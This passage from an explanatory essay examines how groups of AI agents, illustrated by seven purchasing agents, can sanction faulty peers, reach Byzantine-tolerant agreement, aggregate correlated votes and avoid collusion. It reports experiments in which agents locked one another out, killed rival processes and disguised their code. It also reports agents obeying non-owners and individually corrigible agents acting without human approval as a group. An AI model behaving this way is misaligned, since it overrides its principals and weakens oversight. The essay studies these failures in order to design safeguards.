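Since the whistleblowers failed partly because they lacked power, one answer is to let agents cut off a rule-breaker's resources, such as its budget, tools or access to shared files. This would be fast and would make the threat of a penalty for cheating credible, which might have kept some of the converts honest. But an accusation can be mistaken or malicious, and a group that acts on it within seconds has little time to check it.

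How sure the group should be depends on the sanction. Let p be the probability that the accused agent has broken the rule, L the loss that the sanction prevents if it has, and K the cost of imposing it on a sound agent. The sanction is worthwhile on average if pL is greater than (1 − p)K, which means

p > K / (K + L).

Suppose suspending the packaging agent for a week would prevent $9,000 of improper payments if it has drifted, and would cost $6,000 in late orders if it hasn't. The firm should suspend it only if p is above 40%. When drift is rare, a flag from an accurate test can still leave p below that, as in the earlier example where only 27% of flags were right. Holding one $4,000 payment until a manager reviews it might cost $200 if the payment is proper, so it is worthwhile if p is above about 5%. This is a good argument for graduated sanctions, because a weak suspicion can justify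 a mild restriction but not a severe one.

The group must also keep track of how strong its suspicions are. *Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems* (Aiersilan and Savitt, 2026) criticises existing safety frameworks for sorting behaviour into good and bad, which discards this uncertainty. Its simulation framework instead gives each interaction a probability of being good. The formula needs such a number, but a probability from a badly calibrated monitor would only make a bad decision look precise.

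Agents that can lock one another out sometimes misuse that power. Anthropic told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. None knew about the others at first. With every model tested, the copies soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly killed the others' processes, and disguised their own code as another agent's. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. With Mythos 5, 98% of the 120 runs ended in a truce, but in some of these one agent had first locked the others out.

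Before the fighting started, every agent in that experiment was following legitimate instructions. An agent that can't see a colleague's instructions may easily mistake conflicting instructions for misconduct. The purchasing agents could face the same problem if one manager told the laboratory agent to reserve the month's budget for urgent supplies, and another told the packaging agent to spend it before a price rise. Each would see the other breaking what it believed was the rule. Mythos 5's record of truces suggests that better models will handle such conflicts better, but that record comes from three copies of one model and may not carry over to agents from different companies.

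Outsiders could also exploit an agent's power to suspend its peers. *Agents of Chaos* describes two weeks in which twenty AI researchers interacted with agents that had email accounts, lasting memory and control of a computer. Some of the agents obeyed people who were not their owners. A supplier could similarly persuade a monitoring agent to suspend a peer that is blocking a doubtful invoice.

The group could require several accusers before it suspends an agent. If one is enough, a single drifted purchasing agent could suspend the six others one by one. With a threshold of three, two drifted agents can't suspend anyone by themselves, but a breach seen by only two sound agents goes unpunished. A majority rule would not have worked in the DeepMind swarm, where only 38 of the 100 agents knew about the cheating, including the 14 who were doing it. A threshold of three would have worked there,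 but it would also have let the 9 exploiters act against the whistleblowers.

Evidence that others can check would help more than extra accusers. Prover-rho had code that anyone could run to see the flaw, whereas an exploiter would have found it much harder to produce such a demonstration against an honest proof. The purchasing firm could similarly let any agent hold a payment for a few hours if it points to the missing delivery record. The hold would lapse unless a manager confirmed it, and an agent that repeatedly raised false alarms would lose the right to place holds. Only a person could suspend an agent. A manager would still have to respond promptly, because even a well-founded hold would lapse if nobody read it in time.

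## Reaching a collective decision when some agents are faulty

If it takes several agents to suspend a colleague, faulty agents may take part in the decision. Premise 4 is that such a group decision overrules the drifted minority and is usually right. There is a precise theoretical limit on how many faulty members a group can have and still reach a common decision. Theory is much less encouraging about whether that decision will be sensible, and small language models often fail to reach one at all.

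Suppose the seven purchasing agents must decide whether to pay a disputed invoice. Agreement means all the sound agents reach the same decision. Validity means the decision reflects what the sound agents thought, so if all of them favour payment, the group pays. Termination means every sound agent eventually decides. Agents that held every payment regardless of the evidence would achieve agreement and termination but not validity. Agents that argued for ever would fail termination, although they would never reach conflicting decisions.

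The difficulty comes from Byzantine faults, in which a member may behave arbitrarily, including by sending different messages to different peers. These faults need not be malicious. Given the same question, a language model might output "pay" for the laboratory agent and "hold" for the fuel agent because its answers vary by chance.

### Why three agents cannot tolerate one fault

*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) presents the problem as a story about several generals who surround a city and must agree by messenger whether to attack or retreat, although some of them may be traitors. A commander sends an order to the others. The loyal generals who receive it must all take the same action as each other, and if the commander is loyal, they must obey the order.

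Three purchasing agents can face the same problem. The packaging agent checks an invoice and tells the laboratory and fuel agents either "pay" or "hold". Those two then compare what they heard. Any one of the three may be faulty.

Suppose the packaging agent tells the laboratory agent "pay", but the fuel agent reports that it was told "hold". If the packaging agent is sound and the fuel agent is lying, the laboratory agent must pay. But the packaging agent may instead be faulty and have given the two agents different answers. The laboratory agent receives the same messages in both cases, so it must pay in both. By the same reasoning, the fuel agent must hold whenever the packaging agent tells it "hold", whatever the laboratory agent reports. So if a faulty packaging agent tells the laboratory agent "pay" and the fuel agent "hold", the two sound agents do opposite things.

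Lamport and colleagues tell readers to be very suspicious of informal arguments like this one, because equally plausible ones have "proved" false results. The conclusion is safe, however, since Pease, Shostak and Lamport had already established it in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (1980). In general, n agents can tolerate f Byzantine faults only if

n ≥ 3f + 1.

Six agents cannot tolerate two faults. If some procedure allowed them to, three agents could run it by playing two parts each. One faulty agent would control only two of the six parts, so the procedure would still work, and three agents would be able to tolerate one fault. Since that is impossible, two faults require at least seven agents, and the purchasing group is just large enough. Lamport and colleagues show that the bound is the same for approximate agreement, where the generals need only attack within ten minutes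 of one another.

A simple procedure lets four agents agree even if one of them is faulty. The sender gives its verdict to the other three, they tell one another what they heard, and each takes the majority of its three values. If the sender is working correctly, a faulty receiver can give each of the others only one false value out of three, so the majority still matches the sender's verdict. If the sender is faulty, the other three are working correctly and relay what they heard accurately, so they all have the same three values and reach the same result.

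With seven agents, two of them faulty, another round is needed in which the agents also pass on one another's reports. Conveying one agent's verdict then takes 6 + 30 + 120 = 156 messages, and conveying all seven takes 1,092. Every sound agent ends up with the same list of seven verdicts and can count the majority for itself. Ordinary software could exchange these messages very quickly, but having a language model write each one would be slow and expensive.

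A high voting threshold gives some protection without all these messages. Suppose the five sound agents split three to two in favour of paying, and two faulty agents tell some colleagues "pay" and others "hold". One agent may count five votes for paying while another counts four for holding. If the threshold is four votes, both results appear to have won. If it is five, only one can win, because each result would need at least three sound votes and there are only five sound agents. Two faulty agents also can't block the other five at that threshold. Of the thresholds Kurishita suggests, 66% therefore suits a group of this size best.

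### Shared boards and signed messages

A shared board can solve the problem that prevents three agents from reaching agreement. If every agent posts its vote on a board that shows all readers the same text, a faulty agent cannot tell one colleague "pay" and another "hold". But an agent that can edit its post between two readings, or post under a colleague's name, can still mislead the others just as it could by private message.

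Digital signatures offer similar protection. An agent uses a secret key to attach to its message a code that anyone can check but only that agent can produce. In the three-agent example, the fuel agent could no longer invent a "hold" from the packaging agent, because it would have to show a message with the packaging agent's signature. If the packaging agent had signed both "pay" and "hold", the other two could show each other the conflicting messages and fall back on a default, such as holding the payment.

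Lamport and colleagues prove that if signatures cannot be forged, the loyal generals can agree on an order however many traitors there are. A vote also requires the sound members to outnumber the faulty ones, so that their shared opinion wins. With signed messages, Pease and colleagues require 2f + 1 members to tolerate f faults, so the seven purchasing agents could tolerate three faults instead of two.

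This works only if each agent's key stays secret. In Anthropic's experiment with conflicting instructions, some agents disguised their code as another agent's. If the purchasing agents run on one server and can read one another's keys, a faulty agent could sign a vote as another agent.

### What the guarantee leaves out

These procedures ensure that the agents reach a common decision, but they don't ensure that the decision is good. Lamport and colleagues want to stop a few traitors from making the loyal generals adopt a bad plan, but they don't try to define what makes a plan bad. They argue that a few traitors can change the result of a majority vote only if the loyal generals are almost evenly split, in which case neither plan could be called bad.

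This seems too lenient when the right decision depends on a fact. Suppose the five sound purchasing agents vote three to two against paying, and two faulty agents vote to pay. Under a bare majority rule, the firm pays by four votes to three. If the supplier never sent the goods, the decision was wrong, however close the vote.

The bound also holds only if the number of faults stays low. Engineers can often treat machine failures as independent, but seven agents running on the same model may all fail at once. Anderson warns that a single feature of a shared environment, such as a company's code library, could make every agent that works there misbehave. Byzantine agreement would then help the faulty agents settle on one decision.

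The proofs also assume that non-faulty members follow the procedure exactly. Well-tested software usually does, but a language model that carries out the procedure by writing messages may not.

### How language models did in a consensus game

The experiments in *Can AI Agents Agree?* tested this. Each sound agent started with a random whole number between 0 and 50. In every round it sent all the others a proposed number and a short justification, then voted to stop or continue. The game ended when two-thirds of all the agents voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. The group succeeded if all the sound agents then held the same number and at least one of them had started with it. No number was worth more than any other, so the agents had no reason to hold out for their own.

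The agents ran on Qwen3-8B or Qwen3-14B, two small open models, in groups of 4, 8 or 16. Even with no Byzantine agents, only 41.6% of 600 runs succeeded. The larger model succeeded in 67.4% of its runs and the smaller one in 15.8%. The success rate also fell as groups grew, from 46.6% with four agents to 33.3% with sixteen. A short program in which each agent announces its starting number and then adopts the lowest would have succeeded every time.

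Most failed runs ran out of time, so the agents' main problem was termination. Some groups were told that Byzantine agents might be present. With the larger model, groups given this warning succeeded in 59.1% of runs, while groups without it succeeded in 75.4% and converged in half the time. Telling the purchasing agents to watch for drifted colleagues could therefore make it harder for them to reach a decision, even if none of the seven has drifted.

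The researchers then added between one and four Byzantine agents to eight sound ones running on the larger model. Adding just one made the success rate collapse. The Byzantine agents mostly kept groups from settling on any result, and rarely led them to stop on an invalid one. The stopping rule helped them, because with four Byzantine agents out of twelve, stopping took eight votes, so every sound agent had to vote to stop if the Byzantine agents refused. Their instructions counted a missed deadline as a win, which gave them a good reason to refuse.

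The results could overstate or understate the problem. The Byzantine agents had to send everyone the same message, so they could not tell different agents different things, as the traitor does in the three-generals problem. But the study tested only one disruptive strategy and two small models from the same family, and larger current models may well do better. Each setting with Byzantine agents also had only 25 runs, so a success rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points.

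The purchasing firm could avoid much of this problem by having each agent submit one verdict, without negotiating, and using ordinary software to count the votes. If an invoice didn't have five votes in favour by the deadline, the payment would stay on hold. The software would ensure agreement and termination, and the models would only have to judge the invoice.

### When the questions are linked

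Even a perfect count can produce nonsense if the group votes on several connected questions. Suppose three agents accept the rule that the firm should pay if, and only if, the invoice is genuine and someone has verified delivery. They vote as follows:

| | Is the invoice genuine? | Is delivery verified? | Should the firm pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packaging agent | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Laboratory agent | Yes | No | No |
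| Fuel agent | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each agent's answers are consistent, but the majority answers contradict each other, because the group holds that both conditions for payment are met and that the firm shouldn't pay. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. The dilemma matters for moral judgements because they usually rest on several other judgements, such as what happened, which rule applies and whether the case is an exception.

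Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that a better voting rule cannot remove the problem in general. No rule can guarantee complete and consistent results on suitably linked questions if it accepts every consistent set of opinions, gives all voters equal weight, and treats all the questions in the same way. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, prove a related theorem that also covers numerical estimates. It applies whenever three or more answers can conflict jointly although any smaller selection of them is compatible, as "yes, yes, no" does in the invoice case. No rule can then satisfy all six of these conditions:

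| Condition | What it requires | What giving it up could involve |
|---|---|---|
| Universality | The rule accepts any combination of consistent opinions | Ruling out some combinations in advance |
| Collective rationality | The group's answers are consistent | Referring inconsistent results to a manager |
| Anonymity | All agents count equally | Letting one agent decide everything |
| Pairwise neutrality | If the group splits between two sets of answers, the rule favours neither | Answering "yes" to a question only if every agent does |
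| Issuewise independence | The result on each question depends only on the votes on that question | Voting on the two facts and deriving the payment decision from them |
| Reinforcement monotonicity | An agent that switches to the group's answers doesn't change them | Averaging estimates, although averages can still be inconsistent |

Dietrich and List consider the last two conditions the easiest to question. It is hard to see why the payment decision should ignore the votes on whether the invoice is genuine and the delivery verified. The three agents pay if they vote only on those facts and apply the rule to the result, but they hold the payment if they vote only on whether to pay. Their opinions are the same in both cases, so whoever chooses the procedure decides whether the payment is made.

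Deriving the payment from the facts also gives agents a reason to misreport. Suppose the laboratory agent thinks the invoice is genuine but also thinks the firm should hold the payment because nobody has verified delivery. If it falsely answers that the invoice is not genuine, the majority answer becomes "no". The firm then holds the payment, as the agent wanted, but also records that the supplier sent a false invoice. Dietrich and List prove that a rule that never rewards misreporting must satisfy both issuewise independence and reinforcement monotonicity, so a rule that violates either condition rewards misreporting in some cases. Agents are less likely to find these cases if they vote before seeing each other's votes.

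Requiring unanimity for every "yes" avoids the contradiction in the invoice case, and it suits a firm that would rather pay late than pay for missing goods. But one faulty agent could block every payment.

The same problem could affect a group that writes its own rules. Suppose the seven agents vote separately on three proposals: to pay small suppliers within a week of delivery, never to pay without a warehouse scan, and to stop scanning deliveries from small suppliers. Any two of these are compatible, but all three together require the firm to pay small suppliers and also forbid it from doing so. If two agents reject only the first proposal, two reject only the second and three reject only the third, each agent's votes are consistent, yet all three proposals pass by majority vote.

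Under a five-vote threshold, the three proposals could not all pass. Each could be rejected by at most two of the seven agents, making six rejections in total, so at least one agent would have to accept all three and contradict itself. For four proposals that conflict only when taken together, the threshold would have to be six to prevent them all from passing. One advantage of Kurishita's near-unanimity requirement for significant changes to the Ethical Baseline is that it helps prevent such inconsistent decisions.

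For a single number, such as how many days to suspend an agent, the median is a good choice. Suppose six agents propose 5, 5, 6, 6, 7 and 7 days, and a faulty agent proposes 60. The average is almost 14 days, but the median is 6. An agent that wants a longer or shorter suspension cannot move the median in that direction by exaggerating. However, when several numbers are linked, their medians can be inconsistent with each other. In an example from Dietrich and List, three experts estimate a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its total output. The product of the first two medians is 2,756 billion euros, but the median for total output is 2,900 billion.

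### Corrigible agents in an incorrigible group

Whatever the group decides, a manager must be able to reverse it. An agent is corrigible if it accepts correction, including being switched off. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) shows that a group may not be corrigible even if each of its agents is, so the firm can't rely on testing each agent separately.

They start from an existing model of a single agent that can act at once, wait for a person's approval, or switch itself off. The agent is unsure whether its action would do good or harm. The advantage of waiting is that the person knows the answer and will probably stop a harmful action. The disadvantage is that people make mistakes and may stop a good one. The agent counts as corrigible if it expects waiting to turn out at least as well as either alternative. Suppose its belief about the action's value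 follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and β measures how error-prone the person is. The agent is then corrigible exactly when

|μ| ≤ σ² / (2β).

An agent that is unsure enough about an action's value will defer to a person. It stops deferring if it becomes confident about that value or expects the person to make many mistakes.

In the main example, two agents each control an advertising campaign, and one manager can stop either. If both campaigns run, they share a budget, so the joint result is 40% of what campaign 1 would earn alone plus 60% of what campaign 2 would earn alone. Each agent expects its own campaign to gain 0.48 and the other to lose 0.48. With σ and β both equal to 1, the limit is 0.5. Since 0.48 is below that limit, each agent is corrigible by itself. When the other campaign is off, an agent expects 0.49 from waiting and 0.48 from acting.

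When both campaigns are possible, the agents stop waiting for the manager's approval. If agent 2 launches its campaign, agent 1 expects −0.10 from launching its own and −0.18 from waiting. If agent 1 launches, agent 2 expects 0.10 from launching and 0.03 from waiting. Launching without approval is the only pair of fixed choices in which neither agent would gain by switching. An agent that waits risks the manager approving only the other agent's campaign, which it expects to lose money. Neither agent wants to escape control for its own sake, and both would receive the same payoff, but they disagree about which campaign is good.

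The example is very close to the limit, and the differences between acting and waiting are small. But Agrawal and colleagues report finding the same effect with several other ways of combining the two values, and they regard it as the norm. However, they also prove that individually corrigible agents remain corrigible as a group if the value of two actions together is the sum of their separate values.

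The analysis is theoretical and mostly concerns two agents that choose simultaneously and cannot communicate. Communication might help in some cases, such as an example in an earlier version of the paper where two countries' AI systems respond to a cyber threat. If both systems wait for approval, each country gets a payoff of 6, and if both act, each gets 3. A country whose system waits while the other acts gets only 2. Each system should therefore do what it expects the other to do, so a credible promise to wait could make both countries better off.

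Purchasing agents that draw on one budget are closer to the advertising example, because approving one order may leave no money for another. With separate budgets, the total value of their orders would be closer to the sum of each order's value. The firm could also have its payment software require a manager's approval, so that the agents cannot act without permission. It should still test the seven agents together, and it may have to design that test itself because, according to Anderson, the system cards that AI companies publish with their models contain hardly any tests of agents in groups.

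## When agreement is evidence and when it is not

A group of agents can follow its voting rules and still make a wrong decision, such as paying for goods that never arrived. Premise 4 therefore also includes the claim that the collective decision is usually right. The usual argument for this is that several agents are unlikely to make the same mistake, which is true only if their mistakes are independent. Language models often fail on the same cases, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than the number of votes suggests.

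### The jury theorem

The argument goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who published his jury theorem in 1785. As Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, summarises it, if voters are each right more often than chance and vote independently, a larger group is more likely to reach the right majority decision, and the probability approaches certainty. For an odd number n of voters, each right with probability p, the chance that the majority is right is

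P = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = (n + 1)/2 to n,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of n.

Majority voting makes a group more accurate than its individual members if they are usually right, but less accurate if they are usually wrong. Suppose each of the seven purchasing agents judges disputed invoices correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others. The chances that exactly four, five, six or seven of them are right are 11.5%, 27.5%, 36.7% and 21.0%, so the majority is right 96.7% of the time. If each agent were right only 40% of the time, the majority would be right 29% of the time.

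Now suppose that in half the cases all seven agents copy one common judgement, perhaps from an old entry in the supplier file, and that this judgement is also right 80% of the time. The majority is then right in about 88% of cases (0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 96.7%). Adding more agents could raise this to at most 90%, because the common judgement is wrong in a fifth of the cases where they copy it.

The effect on unanimous verdicts is larger. Seven independent agents would all be wrong on about one invoice in 78,000, but with the copying they are all wrong on one in ten. A unanimous verdict is then right only 83% of the time, whereas a majority verdict with at least one dissenter is right 96% of the time, because a split vote happens only when the agents judge separately. This example shows how unanimity can mislead, but real agents don't switch so neatly between copying and judging, and their unanimous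 verdicts are usually better than their split ones.

A standard formula expresses the loss of information as an effective number of voters:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Here ρ is the average correlation between the agents' errors. It is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err on the same cases. In the copying example ρ is 0.5, so the seven agents provide about as much information as 1.75 independent ones.

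### How alike the agents are

In Anthropic's August 2026 experiments, agents running on one model often made the same choices. When 30 agents started building a game at the same time, 18 of them gave their working copy of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". Such sameness can also cause damage. Agents that shared a job queue all tried to get ahead by sending constant requests, and in one run 2.4 million requests led to only 117 accepted jobs. Anthropic expects agents with different histories and makers to vary more than this, though still less than people would.

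*Scaling Sameness*, an explainer from the Australian research organisation Gradient Institute, warns that a shared failure looks exactly like successful corroboration, because every agent confidently reaches the same answer and nothing raises an alarm. It advises treating unanimity on an unusual or ambiguous case as a possible warning sign.

Models from different companies still tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On a leaderboard of 71 models, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the wrong answers. Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

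Other researchers have measured how much evidence a panel of models provides. Kohli asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and used the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models choose the better of two responses. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested models on rough numerical estimates, and *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) tested them on forecasts.

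| Models and task | Correlation of errors | Effective number of voters | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine models judging pairs of sentences | 0.39 | 2.2 | Kohli |
| Ten judges built from five small open models, comparing responses | 0.21 | 3.5 | Hossain and colleagues |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, comparing responses | 0.56 | 1.4 | Hossain and colleagues |
| Thirty estimates from different small models | 0.59 | 1.65 | *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* |
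| GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini making forecasts | 0.77 | 1.2 (from the formula) | *The Oracle's Fingerprint* |

For comparison, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* gives a typical correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

Kohli's nine judges reached 72.0% accuracy by majority vote, and the best single judge reached 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with an expected 99.99% for independent judges. People also disagree about many of the sentences, so some of these errors may be reasonable minority readings. But the panel had about the same effective number of voters, 2.0, when it compared responses.

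Using better models doesn't eliminate shared errors either. Hossain and colleagues tested three leading models that were right 92% of the time on average, but made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. The cause is not known. Better models may fail mainly on the hard cases, but when Hossain and colleagues adjusted for how hard the smaller models found each case, the result changed little.

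Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, derive what shared errors mean for very large groups. In their model, a common factor influences every agent's judgement, and ρ is the correlation it creates between the agents' underlying scores. If each agent is right with probability p, the error rate of a majority vote approaches

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ),

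where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. They measured correlations of about 0.6 between open models from different families. If each agent is right 80% of the time, that leaves an error rate of about 14% however many agents vote. A single agent would be wrong 20% of the time, so the group helps, but far less than Condorcet's formula promises.

A majority vote is more likely to be right when a question has many possible wrong answers. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) explains that the right answer can win the most votes even if fewer than half the agents find it, as long as the wrong answers are scattered. This might help seven agents adding up a long invoice, because arithmetic mistakes can produce many different totals. A choice between paying and holding has only one wrong answer, so every mistaken agent votes for it. Even when there are several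 wrong answers, models can settle on the same plausible one. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions.

### Reaching consensus by chance

Some questions have several defensible answers, and a group can settle on one of them without evidence for it. Suppose the purchasing firm is short of cash and the agents must decide whether to pay the smallest suppliers first or those that have waited longest. *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (Tanaka, 2026) models how such a group reaches agreement.

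Each agent has a belief state, which is a list of probabilities, one for each option. All seven agents start at 50% for each. At every step the model picks a random speaker and a random listener. The speaker draws one option according to its probabilities and states it. If the packaging agent happens to draw "smallest first", its message doesn't reveal that the choice was a toss-up. The listener then updates its belief state from x to

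x′ = (1 − α)x + αy,

where y is 1 for the option it heard and 0 for the other, and α is how strongly it adapts. With α = 0.2, the laboratory agent moves from 50% to 60% for "smallest first". When it later speaks, it will name that option 60% of the time, so it will probably pass on the packaging agent's random choice as if it were a view of its own. If agents could send their full list of probabilities, all seven would stay at 50%.

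Tanaka calls this memetic drift, by analogy with genetic drift, the random change in how common a gene is. (It is unrelated to an agent drifting from its values.) To measure agreement, Tanaka averages the agents' probabilities for each option, squares the averages and adds them up. The total U runs from 1/K, when K options are evenly balanced, to 1 at full consensus. From an even start, one exchange raises U on average by

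(α² / mN²)(1 − 1/K),

where N is the number of agents and m is the number of options the speaker draws for each message. One exchange can shift the group's average by no more than about α/N, and U grows with the square of that shift, hence the N². The number of exchanges needed for consensus grows in proportion to mN²/α², so a group of fourteen needs about four times as many as a group of seven.

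A slight bias changes the odds. With two options, a bias of strength h in what speakers say gives the favoured option a chance of winning of about

1 / (1 + e^(−mNh/α)).

Suppose h is 0.02, so that an undecided speaker names one option 50.5% of the time. With one option per message and α = 0.5, that option wins 57% of the time among seven agents and 98% of the time among a hundred. The consensus is close to random in the small group and in the large group mostly reflects a bias too small to notice in any one agent, and neither chance nor that bias makes the chosen option better.

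Tanaka tested the scaling laws in groups of GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 agents that named an object using made-up labels. Early movement towards agreement fell roughly as 1/N², and the time to consensus grew roughly as N². When GPT-4o agents chose between "dog" and "cat", the winner varied from run to run in groups of eight, but groups of 800 consistently chose "cat". The version for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, *Memetic Drift in Multi-Agent LLMs*, adds a test in which agents choose among municipal budget plans with neutral code names.

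These experiments provide a baseline, because agreement that would arise anyway by chance or bias is no evidence of good reasoning. They don't show that chance decides a discussion of a real invoice, since the agents had no facts to discover and gave no reasons. The firm could put the cash question to several separate groups of seven and swap the order of the options. If the groups disagree, chance probably decided the matter. If they all agree, they may have found a good reason or may share a bias. Testing agents one at a time won't settle which, as the letter-matching games showed. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint et al., 2026) reports that interaction can even overturn the biases of individual models.

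### Facts that only one agent knows

An agent that disagrees with the others may be the only one with the decisive fact. Psychologists call this a hidden profile when the facts known to everyone favour the wrong option, as in Anthropic's experiment with four voting agents. *Consilience* (2026) traces the research on such tasks to Stasser and Titus in 1985.

In that experiment, only the Mythos 5 groups usually chose the better option. If all four agents had voted by coin toss, that option would have received at least three votes 31% of the time. The other models' groups chose it 17% to 36% of the time, which is at best slightly better than chance. The jury theorem predicts poor group decisions here even if the agents don't copy each other, because each agent's own evidence favors the worse option.

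Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, investigated where such groups go wrong. In one of their 65 tasks, four agents must choose one of three evacuation sites. All of them know that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. One knows that the river is just below the bridge to West City, and another that a dam is about to release water. The other two know that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town and that a fire is blocking the truck. The agents can rule out West City and East Town, leaving North Hill, only by combining these facts.

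Across 15 models, groups were right 30.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for a single agent with all the facts. When every GPT-4.1 agent had to disclose everything it knew in its first message, accuracy on 18 of the tasks rose from 3.7% to 92.6%. The agents could use the facts once they had them, so the groups failed because the facts didn't come out in discussion. Discussion helped larger groups less, raising accuracy by 35 percentage points in groups of three but by less than one point in groups of seven, although only five tasks had seven agents. These models are older than Mythos 5, whose success in Anthropic's experiment suggests that better models can overcome much of the problem.

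Agents may also hide disagreement. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, asked agents for their answers both in the discussion and in a separate query that promised nobody else would see the reply. They say that an agent withholds dissent if it privately disagreed with the majority but publicly gave the majority's answer. In their model, let c be how often agents withhold dissent, a how often an agent that does so also adopts the majority's answer privately, and γ the net rate at which visible disagreement moves agents towards the right answer. A small minority with the right answer grows only if (1 − c)γ is greater than ca, which means that c must be below

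c* = γ / (γ + a).

If γ is 0.3 and a is 0.5, the critical rate is 37.5%. The minority grows by about 6% a round when agents withhold dissent 30% of the time, and shrinks by about 10% a round when they withhold it half the time.

On three of the four sets of tasks, agents gained less from discussion the further they were above their critical rate, as the model predicts. On the fourth, the relation was unclear. Agents that reasoned before answering tended to state their dissent more often, but they also adopted the majority's answer more readily and mostly shared evidence for their own choice. Switching reasoning off increased the gain from discussion. A firm should therefore not assume that seven agents that reason carefully on their own will deliberate well together.

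### Remedies and their costs

The easiest remedy is to have the agents judge separately before they see one another's verdicts. This prevents them from copying during the vote, and it may reduce accuracy only slightly when they all have the same facts. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) reports a finding by Choi and colleagues that debate and independent answering did not differ significantly in accuracy when the answers were combined in the same way.

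But separate voting fails on a hidden profile, so the agents need to exchange facts first. Li and colleagues tried a procedure in which each agent shared one or two relevant facts and a reason the leading option might be wrong, then summarised the evidence before voting. Accuracy with GPT-4.1 rose from 3.7% to 80.0%. The purchasing agents could post what they know about an invoice and then submit sealed verdicts. This takes extra messages, and each agent has to read all the evidence. It also doesn't remove errors the agents share because of their training.

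Using different models addresses those errors more directly, but the results are mixed. Li and Hai found that repeated votes from one model were nearly identical, with a median correlation of 1.00, so seven agents on one model gain little from voting on the same evidence. Models from different families were less correlated. In *Hidden Clones* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, the correlation was 0.67 within a family and 0.53 across families, yet all 17 models together were worth fewer than three independent voters. Li and Hai also found no clear advantage in using models from different families once they adjusted for ability and task.

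Mixing strong and weak models adds more independence, because they tend to fail on different cases. Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five small ones and raised the effective number of voters from 1.9 to 3.8. The weaker votes can cost accuracy, though. This mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time on one dataset, where the panel of GPT, Claude and Grok reached 93.3%. On another, about the safety of responses, the mixed panel did better, with 71.3% against 68.0%. Different models may also read the firm's rules differently, which slows coordination. (They may find it harder to collude as well.)

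Giving agents different evidence can help even when they share a model. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) used three classifiers built on one model to identify speakers in council meetings. The classifiers received different inputs and made partly complementary errors, and their majority vote outperformed each one alone. The purchasing firm could also use a source that isn't a language model. In the copying example, a vote can be right at most 90% of the time however many agents take part, so a warehouse scan that was right 95% of the time would be more accurate.

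Protecting dissent has the least predictable effect. In Mansuri and colleagues' experiments, agents withheld dissent less often when instructed to answer honestly and more often when instructed to value cohesion. Li and colleagues appointed one agent in four to argue against the others, which raised the accuracy of GPT-4.1 groups from 23% to 49% but lowered that of Gemini 2.5 Flash groups from 89% to 31%. A permanent opponent can disrupt a group that was already sharing its facts well. The firm would do better to let any agent record a dissent with supporting evidence and have a manager review it.

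Even this would miss the worst shared errors, because nobody dissents from them. In the copying example, a manager who is always right could review every split verdict, about 40% of invoices, and the error rate would fall only from 11.7% to 10.0%. The manager would learn more by also checking a few unanimous verdicts against the warehouse's records. All seven agents are wrong in about one in six unanimous verdicts, so a random sample of twenty would have a 97% chance of including at least one such mistake.

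## Cooperation and collusion told apart

A group of agents that shares values, checks its members and votes well could still use those abilities against the people it serves. Premise 5 is that it will not. To test this premise, the purchasing firm must distinguish collusion from the cooperation it wants, but the two can look the same from outside. For example, seven agents that share information about a supplier may be saving the firm money or covering up a missing shipment.

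### What makes cooperation wrongful

Competition economists define collusion by its effect on buyers. In *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2007), sellers collude tacitly when they coordinate, even without an explicit agreement, to raise prices or profits at consumers' expense. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond and colleagues, 2025) defines collusion more broadly as secretive cooperation between two or more parties at the expense of others, which usually also breaks a law, a rule or an ethical standard. *Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) audits teams of agents that are supposed to work together, and defines collusion as some members coordinating to steer the team away from its intended objective.

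| Definition | Who is wronged | What standard the agents break | Must it be secret? |
|---|---|---|---|
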